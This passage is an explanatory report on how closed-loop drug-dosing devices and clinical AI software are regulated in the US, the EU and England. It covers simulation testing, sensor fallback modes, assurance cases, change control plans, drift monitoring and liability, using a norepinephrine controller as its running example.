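Animal studies should address questions that other tests cannot answer. Researchers have to justify the choice of animal and consider how its response differs from a patient's. They should also account for differences in duration, because the half-hour tests on anaesthetised beagles described earlier provide little evidence about a patient with septic shock who needs norepinephrine for days. Animal studies of safety must follow a binding US regulation on laboratory practice. The FDA will also consider alternatives to animal tests.

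In human-factors testing, researchers look for errors as staff use the device. Participants should have the same training that real users will get. If the instructions rely on a nurse to recognise danger and step in, the FDA wants test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard, and simply telling nurses in the manual to monitor the patient would not be enough.

The FDA gives no specific recommendations for clinical studies of closed-loop devices because the devices and their risks vary widely. It does recommend that the labelling describe the conditions of any testing, including how long the device ran. A hospital could then see, for instance, that researchers had tested a controller for only two hours per patient.

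### What makes a simulated patient credible

A simulated patient is a set of equations that predicts how the body will respond to treatment. The FDA recommends judging it by its intended use, because its predictions can look realistic on a graph and still be wrong for that use. For example, a model that predicts how blood pressure responds to norepinephrine during surgery may be unsuitable for testing a controller in septic shock.

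The manufacturer has to check that the computer solves the model's equations correctly, then compare its predictions with measurements from people or animals. These measurements should be independent of the data used to build the model. Otherwise the comparison may only show that the model can reproduce the data it was fitted to. If the measurements come from animals, the manufacturer also has to explain why the result should apply to people.

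The model used to test a controller should generally differ from the one used to design it. Engineers often design with a simple model of how the drug affects one vital sign. If they test with the same model, they will miss any bodily response it leaves out.

A credible set of simulated patients must also vary as much as real ones. The earlier example of a controller with minute-old readings shows why. Its more cautious version changed the infusion by 0.2 millilitres an hour for each mmHg of error, and the patient's pressure rose by 2 mmHg for each millilitre an hour. With that one-minute delay, the pressure settles only if

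adjustment per mmHg × pressure rise per ml/h < 1

For the original patient, the product is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and the pressure settles within about seven minutes. For a patient three times as sensitive, the product is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, and the same controller would make the pressure swing repeatedly between 50 and 98 mmHg. A manufacturer that simulated 10,000 patients like the first one would not find this problem.

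The simulation should also include changes within one patient and outside disturbances, such as a new drug or a change of position. The manufacturer can then vary the model's assumptions to see which affect the result. If a small change in assumed sensitivity makes a stable controller unstable, the manufacturer needs better data on sensitivity or a more cautious controller.

### When the pressure sensor disconnects

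The FDA illustrates fallback modes with the example of a device whose sensor disconnects while it is delivering a drug. The device alerts the user and switches to "open-loop" delivery at a predetermined level, meaning it no longer adjusts the dose to the patient's response. The FDA does not name a drug in the example and leaves the choice of level to the manufacturer.

Suppose the device is a norepinephrine controller giving the bowel surgery patient 9 millilitres an hour when the cable from her pressure transducer comes loose.

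| Fallback | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Stop the pump | Her pressure falls within one to two minutes |
| Keep the latest rate | Safe if the rate was steady, but it may already reflect false readings |
| Use the average rate from the five minutes before the fault | Avoids most of the effect of false readings, but may be too low if she was getting worse |
| Switch to a fixed standard rate | Too much for some patients and too little for others |

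The five-minute average is probably the best default for a stable patient. If her dose had been rising steadily, the latest reliable rate would be safer than the average. Either choice is only a temporary measure, because the device can no longer detect a change in her needs.

The device should sound an urgent alarm and could start an arm cuff to give staff some blood pressure readings. It should not use those readings to adjust the dose unless the manufacturer has designed and tested the controller for the cuff's slower measurements. A nurse also needs to come to the bedside to find out what has disconnected, because the patient may be losing blood if the tubing has come off the arterial catheter.

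The screen should show why automatic control stopped, how to fix the fault, how much norepinephrine the patient has received, and her recent vital signs. Once the nurse reconnects the cable and checks the transducer's height, the device has to confirm again that its entrance criteria are met. The FDA recommends that it also prompt for any treatment the patient received in the meantime. If a doctor gave a quick injection of another vasopressor, her blood pressure might be temporarily high, and a controller without that information could reduce the norepinephrine too much.

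### An assurance case for the disconnected sensor

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For this fault, the main claim might be that an adult in intensive care will continue to receive adequate norepinephrine until a nurse takes over. The table shows an invented assurance case, including the evidence a manufacturer would need to collect.

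| Supporting claim | Argument | Evidence needed | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device detects the fault within 5 seconds | The pulse disappears from the signal | 300 disconnections in hardware tests, with none missed | A loose connection may leave a faint, false pulse |
| The fallback rate is safe for 10 minutes | The rate was working before the fault | Tests on varied simulated patients, then clinical data | The patient may be bleeding |
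| A nurse takes over within 10 minutes | The alarm goes to a second nurse if the first does not respond | Human-factors tests with night staffing | Several devices may fail at once |
| Automatic control restarts safely | The device starts from the current rate and asks about other treatment | Hardware tests after different manual doses | Staff may forget to record an injection |

The safety argument fails if any necessary part of it fails. Even perfect fault detection would not keep a patient safe if a nurse took 20 minutes to arrive and the fallback rate was safe for only 10.

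By the rule of three, a device that detects a disconnected sensor in all of 300 tests could still plausibly miss up to 1% of disconnections. If a sensor disconnects once every ten patient-days, a 20-bed unit using the device for every patient would have two disconnections a day. At a 1% miss rate, one disconnection would go undetected every 50 days on average.

A dose limit can make such a miss less dangerous. If the controller mistakes the lost signal for a very low pressure, it will keep raising the infusion rate. If it adds 1 millilitre an hour every minute, the rate would reach 19 millilitres an hour after ten minutes. The patient's pressure would then be about 90 mmHg, assuming, as before, that each millilitre an hour adds 2.5 mmHg. With a limit of 12 millilitres an hour, her pressure would rise only to about 73 mmHg. The manufacturer should add the limit to the case as a separate safeguard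 and test it with the fault detector switched off.

The FDA's 2014 guidance, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, already recommends that manufacturers of ordinary infusion pumps submit their safety evidence as an assurance case, which links claims about hazards to arguments and test results. A reviewer can then look for a hazard with no evidence behind it, instead of piecing the argument together from separate test reports.

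In its closed-loop guidance, the FDA does not ask for an assurance case for the whole device, but it recommends following the pump guidance when developing a pump for a closed loop. A manufacturer that made a case only for the pump could leave out the most important failures, such as a correctly working pump delivering a dangerous dose because of a false reading.

### Comments on the draft guidance

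The FDA published a draft of its closed-loop guidance in December 2021. *Device companies urge FDA to refine guidance on PCLC devices* (Eglovitch, 2022) reported on the response when seventeen comments were available. *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback* (Al-Faruque, 2023) described several of the later changes.

| Comment | Final guidance |
|---|---|
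| BD asked for devices that control body temperature to be included | Includes them as an example |
| GE asked for sensor drift to be listed as a risk | Lists it |
| Medtronic asked for sensor failure to be listed as a risk | Recommends monitoring for sensor faults where necessary |
| GE asked for a format and examples for analysing use hazards | Recommends the analysis but gives no format |
| Medtronic asked for a note on what does not count as a physiologic variable | Keeps the definition without the note |

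In its final guidance, the FDA changed one detail of Medtronic's proposal on sensor failure. Medtronic had suggested switching to a backup sensor or to "state estimation", which means calculating a likely value from other information, but the guidance refers to backup sensors or fallback modes. That is a safer default for norepinephrine, because an estimated blood pressure could look normal while the patient's real pressure was falling. The guidance does not forbid estimation, though, and a manufacturer could try to show that it works.

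The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) suggested grouping devices by factors such as how robust their sensors are and how easily staff can observe the system. It also argued that operating rooms are particularly safe for automated anaesthesia because an anaesthesia provider is always present. The final guidance does not group devices this way, though the FDA lists the type of sensor and the setting among the factors that affect design and testing.

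ASA's point about operating rooms is reasonable, and Japan's regulator relied on similar supervision when it approved AsisTIVA. But it also implies that success in an operating room alone would not justify using the same device in an intensive care unit, where one nurse may look after several patients.

### What the guidance leaves open

The guidance sets no general numerical threshold for safety, such as how often a controller may miss a disconnected sensor or how far blood pressure may fall during a handover. ISO 14971 also leaves such limits to the manufacturer. Two companies could both follow the standard's process and still disagree on whether to accept the undetected disconnection every 50 days in the example.

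Safety thresholds for a particular drug and setting are more realistic than a single threshold for every device, because a ten-minute interruption is far more dangerous with norepinephrine than with insulin. The FDA came close to setting such a threshold for Sedasys when it required evidence that anaesthesia professionals needed to rescue no more than 1 patient in 1,000. A similar limit for closed-loop norepinephrine would let hospitals compare devices and help researchers calculate how large a trial has to be.

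Machine learning is another gap, because the FDA states that the guidance is not intended to give specific recommendations on it. The FDA advises manufacturers to discuss their design and test plans with the agency. It does ask them to describe the model, how they trained it, how they divided the data between training and testing, and how well the patients in the data represent the patients the device is meant for.

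These descriptions would help a reviewer spot a model trained on the wrong patients. They would not show whether a learned dosing policy is safe in a situation that rarely appears in the records, such as leaving a severely ill patient untreated. The IEC's closed-loop standard covers neural networks, so the standard's general requirements for specifying and testing a controller still apply to a manufacturer that claims compliance. But the correct response is much harder to specify for a learned policy that has no target pressure.

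## Rules for learned software and monitoring after release

The FDA's closed-loop guidance leaves machine learning mostly to other rules. Those rules apply only to software that is legally a medical device, which excludes some clinical software in the US.

### When US law treats software as a device

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the law. Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

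1. It does not process a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a monitor or laboratory instrument.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a test result or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

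The first criterion depends partly on how often the software gets a reading. One glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous sensor is a pattern. The FDA accepts that the two lie on a continuum.

The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning, and because people over-rely on automated suggestions more when they have to act fast. How far ahead software predicts can therefore determine whether the device rules apply to it. Software that estimates someone's future risk of heart trouble from their weight, smoking and test results may be exempt, but the same software predicting an event in the next 24 hours would not be.

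### The January 2026 revision

The FDA relaxed its reading of the law on 6 January 2026. The law firm Covington (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, had accused the agency of adding conditions not in the statute. The agency issued the revision without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size.

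The FDA's main relaxation is for software that gives a single answer. The agency still treats a specific instruction as failing the third criterion, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic for a clinician to consider.

A second version followed on 29 January. It removed leftover references to time-critical decisions from the discussion of the third criterion, but urgency still counts under the fourth. Sepsis alarms therefore remain devices, as they were in the 2022 guidance. According to TechTarget, that guidance also listed software that identifies deteriorating patients.

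Goodman and Morgan expect the relaxation to let many generative AI tools, including some that suggest diagnoses, reach clinics without FDA review. The day after the first revision, the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The 29 January document still refers readers to that guidance, so a company looking for the FDA's policy on clinical evidence could easily be confused.

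### A sepsis alarm and a dosing agent

The first three rows of the table come from the FDA's examples. The fourth adapts the agency's antibiotic example, and the last two apply the criteria to the patient recovering from bowel surgery.

| Software | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detects sepsis from the patient's record and raises an alarm | Device | Specific output for an urgent decision |
| Analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings and warns of deterioration | Device | As above, and it also analyses a pattern |
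| Lists several intravenous fluids after daily blood tests | Exempt if staff can review the basis | Offers options, with time to consider them |
| Suggests one antibiotic for a non-urgent infection | FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if staff can review the basis | Only one suitable option |
| Tells a nurse to raise norepinephrine from 6 to 9 ml/h | Device | Analyses a pressure signal and gives an urgent instruction |
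| Raises the rate itself | Device | Leaves no recommendation for anyone to review |

The description in the first row fits both TREWS, which the FDA cleared in April 2026, and sepsis models built into record systems. A language model is not exempt just because it can explain itself. If an agent has to change a norepinephrine dose within two minutes, the nurse has too little time to check even an excellent explanation.

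The test is limited because it depends on what the maker intends the software to do. In the fluid example, if a hospital requires nurses to start the first fluid on the list, that rule removes the clinician's review, but the maker's product may still be exempt. Something similar happened to Adam Hart, except that the software in his case raised an alarm.

The fourth criterion also requires only that software make a review possible. In the eye-tracking experiment, doctors did not clearly look at explanations more often when a dose was unsafe. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability tests to show that their software meets the criterion. These tests would be more convincing if they included wrong recommendations.

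### Predetermined change control plans

A company that retrains a model after the FDA has authorised it may need a new application, because the change could affect safety. Since December 2022, US law has offered an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The company describes future changes in its original application, and the FDA reviews them with the device.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. The current edition (2025) has the same structure. The plan can cover updates that people install and updates that the software makes automatically. According to FDA Law Blog, the changes must generally stay within the device's intended use.

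In one FDA example, the maker of an intensive care alarm has a plan that allows it to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided sensitivity stays within a set margin. If retraining achieves this, the maker can release the update. If the retrained model also predicts instability before it starts, the maker cannot advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan included no method for testing it.

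The FDA example closest to dosing is software that recommends ventilator settings. Its maker may retrain it for a group of patients who were scarce in the original data and adapt it to particular hospitals. But if the maker has to use a reference standard other than the one in the protocol, the update needs a new application, even though the plan included the change.

Suppose the norepinephrine controller uses a learned model to estimate how much each patient's blood pressure rises for each extra millilitre per hour. The maker's plan allows retraining on data from more adults in intensive care. The updated controller must then pass fixed tests on simulated patients and on new patient data.

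| Change | Does the plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retrain on 2,000 more adults and pass every test | Yes |
| Retrain, but replace one of the planned tests | No, because the maker did not follow the protocol |
| Raise the maximum rate from 12 to 20 ml/h | No, because the plan did not include it |
| Start vasopressin automatically | No, because this is a new treatment |
| Use the controller for children | No, because this is outside the intended use |

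Each of the last four changes would probably need a new application. The current guidance includes a flowchart for such decisions (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). If a company departs from its plan, the FDA may seize the device or seek a court order.

The wording of the tests also matters because it determines which version each update is compared with. Suppose an alarm starts with a sensitivity of 80%, and each update may be up to 2 percentage points worse than the version before. After ten updates, sensitivity could be 60% without any update breaking the rule. Comparing every update with the original, as the FDA does in its intensive care example, would keep sensitivity at 78% or above. Similarly, a company that wants clearance by showing equivalence to a device with a plan must by law compare its product with the version from before any changes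 under that plan.

Change control plans suit alarms better than learned dosing policies. A maker can test an updated alarm on past patients by checking whether it would have flagged those who became ill. For a new dosing policy, the maker would have to rely on off-policy evaluation, which can make a bad policy look good. Until there is a better test, the maker would struggle to set a pass mark that the FDA should trust.

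### US guidance still in draft

The FDA has also drafted broader guidance on AI-enabled devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It covers applications and the management of a product throughout its life, and includes an example of a model card, a short summary of how a model works and performs. Each page is marked "Not for Implementation". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising the guidance is among the agency's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026.

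The FDA also plans to draft advice on generative AI, which includes language-model agents. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency has received hundreds of comments from patients, healthcare providers and companies. For now, a company developing a language-model agent to control a pump would have to rely on more general rules and discussions with the agency.

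### The European Union

Under Rule 11 of the EU's medical device regulation, software that informs treatment or diagnosis normally belongs in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if a resulting decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to class III if the decision could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. A missed case of sepsis can cause death, but the maker of a sepsis alarm could argue that the alarm only prompts an examination and so belongs in a lower class. Closed-loop devices can also fall into class III under Rule 22.

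The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI. A medical device that uses AI is generally high-risk if an outside body must assess it, as is required from class IIa upwards. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that only a narrow group of devices that makers can certify themselves may avoid this classification. A controller that only follows a formula written by engineers probably falls outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover rules defined solely by people.

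Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject its output and intervene. They must also be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a button or similar procedure.

For norepinephrine, a safe state would mean ending automatic control while the pump continues at a suitable fallback rate. Article 14 sets no limit on how many patients one nurse may supervise and no deadline for the nurse to respond.

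These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, according to DLA Piper, but the EU postponed them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* reports that the Council adopted the package on 29 June 2026. The law firm VdA gives the new date for high-risk AI in regulated products as 2 August 2028. Other high-risk systems must comply from 2 December 2027.

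Besides a delay, device companies wanted the EU to apply the high-risk requirements through the device regulation alone, Taylor Wessing reports, but the final compromise kept both laws in force. This may cause less duplication than it seems, because assessors can check human oversight and the other AI requirements during the ordinary device assessment, according to DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*. Assessors have until 2 February 2028 to apply for the authority to do so, only six months before the rules take effect.

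DQS also describes a separate proposal from the European Commission's health department to take AI medical devices out of the high-risk rules altogether. If this became law, Article 14 might never apply to a dosing controller, but the device regulation would still require the manufacturer to show that the controller is safe.

### DCB0129, DCB0160 and AMLAS

England divides responsibility for the safety of health software between the maker and the hospital. Two NHS standards set out their duties, DCB0129 for makers and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy the software. Both are mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. Software that is a medical device must also meet the UK's device regulations.

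Under the two standards, the maker and the hospital each appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and write a safety case. The officer is a registered clinician trained in managing risk. The hospital cannot simply adopt the maker's documents, because some hazards depend on how the hospital uses the software.

| Hazard from a sepsis alarm | Who can best control it |
|---|---|
| The model reads a missing blood test as a normal result | Maker |
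| The threshold is too high for this hospital's patients | Hospital, using the maker's data |
| The alarm goes to a nurse who is on a break | Hospital |
| A protocol requires fluids even for patients with kidney failure | Hospital |
| An update changes the meaning of a score of 35 | Maker, who must warn the hospital |

Neither standard is specific to machine learning. The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) partly fills this gap by showing developers how to build an assurance case for a learned model. Its six stages are shown here for the model that estimates a patient's response to norepinephrine.

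| AMLAS stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Define the model's role and context | Adults in intensive care who have an arterial catheter |
| Set safety requirements | The estimate must be within 30% of the true response for 95% of patients |
| Manage the data | Include enough patients who respond unusually strongly |
| Train the model | Record why the developers chose this design |
| Verify the model | Test it on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data |
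| Deploy the model | Check that the controller rejects estimates outside a safe range |

The second stage is arguably the most valuable because it links a statistical measure to a danger for the patient. Developers could simulate unusually sensitive patients, as in the earlier example of delayed readings, to work out how large an error the controller can tolerate, instead of choosing 30% because it sounds reasonable.

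AMLAS is voluntary and does not supply the numbers. It covers only the learned part of a device, so it does not protect against a misplaced pressure transducer.

### Drift

A model can become less accurate without any change to its code when the patients, the treatments or the data change. This is called drift. For example, a ward may begin to admit older patients, or a laboratory may replace a machine with one that gives slightly higher results.

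Hospitals can reduce the initial risk by testing a model on their own records, then running it with its output hidden from staff before putting it into use. Local testing matters because the same model can need very different thresholds at different health systems, as Epic's second sepsis model did. But a test measures only how the model performs at that time, so somebody has to keep checking it.

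How long it takes to notice drift depends on the number of patients who become ill. If sensitivity falls from p0 to p1, then

cases needed ≈ [(1.645 × √(p0 × (1 − p0)) + 0.84 × √(p1 × (1 − p1))) / (p0 − p1)]²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall and, if nothing has changed, a 5% chance of a false warning. The table applies it to a hospital with 30 sepsis cases a month and an alarm that used to catch 80% of them.

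| Sensitivity falls to | Cases needed | Time needed | Extra cases missed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29 | 1 month | 6 |
| 70% | 109 | 4 months | 11 |
| 75% | 418 | 14 months | 21 |

The smallest fall leads to the most missed cases because it goes unnoticed for so long. Ten hospitals of this size could detect it in about six weeks if they shared their results. Even this estimate is optimistic, because a hospital has to find every case of sepsis that the software missed, and the alarms affect which cases appear in the records.

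Engineers can detect some causes of drift much sooner by monitoring the data going into the model. If the average potassium result on a ward jumps overnight, the cause is more likely to be a changed machine than a change in every patient. A hospital could also track how often staff override a dosing controller and how often the controller reaches its maximum rate.

If a recent update causes a problem, restoring the previous version may be the quickest remedy. The FDA asks makers to consider in their change control plans whether they will have criteria for doing this. It also asks how they will track adverse events for each update, which is possible only if the device's log records the running version. If a log entry reads "norepinephrine raised to 12 ml/h" without a version number, investigators could be unable to tell whether the old or new model set the dose.

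### Incident reports and the Alaris recall

US device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, usually within 30 days of learning about them. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths that a device may have caused or contributed to. These duties do not cover software that is exempt from the device definition, so the FDA may never learn of its faults.

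Reports also depend on somebody suspecting the device. Unlike a pump that stops with an error code, a sepsis model that gives an ill patient a low score appears to be working normally, and staff may blame the illness for any harm. The FDA's questions for change control plans include how the maker will track wrong diagnoses that do not qualify as adverse events. Outside researchers could also look for patterns of such errors, but Goodman and Morgan warn that researchers' access to the data will depend on companies choosing to share it.

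The Alaris infusion pump shows how long a correction can take even when a fault is known. In February 2020 its manufacturer, BD, began a recall over software and system errors that could delay or interrupt an infusion, or make it run too slowly or too fast. The recall covered about 774,000 devices in the US, and the FDA put it in its most serious class. The agency's notice cited reports of 55 injuries and one death.

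Hospitals can keep using a device after it is recalled. Most of these pumps stayed in use while BD gave staff instructions for avoiding the errors and worked on new software. BD announced FDA clearance of the updated system in July 2023, almost three and a half years after the recall began. BD then had to update or replace the pumps already in hospitals.

Removing hundreds of thousands of pumps at once would probably have harmed more patients than it protected. But during those years, safety depended on nurses remembering the instructions. A closed-loop device could make such interim measures harder to carry out, because a nurse who no longer sets the rate has fewer chances to avoid a programming fault. It would help if staff could turn off automatic control and keep using the pump by hand.

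The delay also explains the appeal of change control plans. A maker with an authorised plan could retrain a drifting model and release it without waiting for another review. It could not use the plan to repair an unforeseen fault, because a plan covers only changes described in advance.

### Models that hospitals build for themselves

Some deterioration systems began in universities and their hospitals, including TREWS at Johns Hopkins and Sepsis Watch at Duke. The four criteria for decision-support software do not depend on who wrote the software. But a hospital that builds a model for its own patients is not selling a product, and regulators and hospitals have long disagreed about the boundary between medical practice and device manufacturing.

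Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, has proposed a separate regulatory category for models that academic medical centres develop and use. *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes his 2026 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, in which he asks Congress to write specific rules for these models. The centres would still be regulated but would not have to meet the requirements for commercial devices. Three experts interviewed by RAPS supported the plan.

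There is a good case for lighter rules for models that hospitals build themselves. A hospital's own developers know how its nurses chart, can talk to them when a model behaves oddly, and can correct the model quickly. Many hospitals could not afford a full FDA application for each model, and requiring one could push them towards commercial products that fit their patients less well.

The case against lighter rules for hospital-built software is that the hospital would be judging its own work. A single hospital may also need more than a year to notice a modest loss of accuracy, as the drift calculation shows. An error in a hospital-built norepinephrine controller would leave as few minutes to intervene as one in a commercial device, so it is hard to see why the hospital's controller should need less testing before its first use. Lighter rules are easier to defend for an alarm that staff have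 an hour to consider.

The EU's device regulation already has a middle category, which lets a health institution make and use its own devices under certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market can meet its patients' needs at an appropriate level. The institution cannot transfer the device to another legal entity, so a successful model must go through the normal process before other hospitals can use it.

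Hospitals can also set their own rules. UChicago Medicine uses a single process to sort every proposed AI product by risk before anyone evaluates it, according to *UChicago Medicine built a front door for every AI product* (Dyrda, 2026). Such a process can direct more attention to dosing software than to software that drafts letters. It protects patients only if departments cannot bypass it, for instance by turning on a new feature in a record system the hospital already owns.

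### Who answers for harm

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals have asked the FDA to hold companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is strong for faults inside the model, which a doctor cannot inspect. It is weaker for faults in how a hospital uses the software, because the maker may not know about a local rule that turns a flag into an order for fluids.

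The American Medical Association (AMA) divides responsibility more evenly. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, describes a brief in which the AMA assigns distinct duties to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations and argues that patients are safe only if all of them are accountable for their part. The AMA is a professional body, so its position does not bind the courts.

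US law may also protect some makers from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims challenging the safety or effectiveness of devices with full premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route. Devices that the FDA clears as equivalent to an existing product, as it did TREWS, generally lack this protection. If a norepinephrine controller with full approval injured a patient, the patient might find it easier to sue the hospital or the nurse than the software's maker.

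An accident may also have several causes. Suppose an update makes the controller underestimate how strongly the bowel surgery patient responds to norepinephrine, so it raises her dose too far. The hospital has already increased the maximum rate from 12 to 20 millilitres an hour to reduce nuisance alarms, and the nurse, who is looking after four patients, silences a warning without reading it. The maker, the hospital and the nurse could each have prevented the injury.

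The nurse is the easiest to blame, because silencing the alarm was the last mistake and the log links it to a named person. But the nurse also had the least power to prevent the accident, because others chose the update, the maximum rate and the number of patients. To see how little power the nurse had, investigators also need the version history, the record of who changed the maximum rate, and that night's staffing. The maker may hold the version history and the hospital the other two, so a contract requiring both to preserve and share their records would help before anyone argues about fault.
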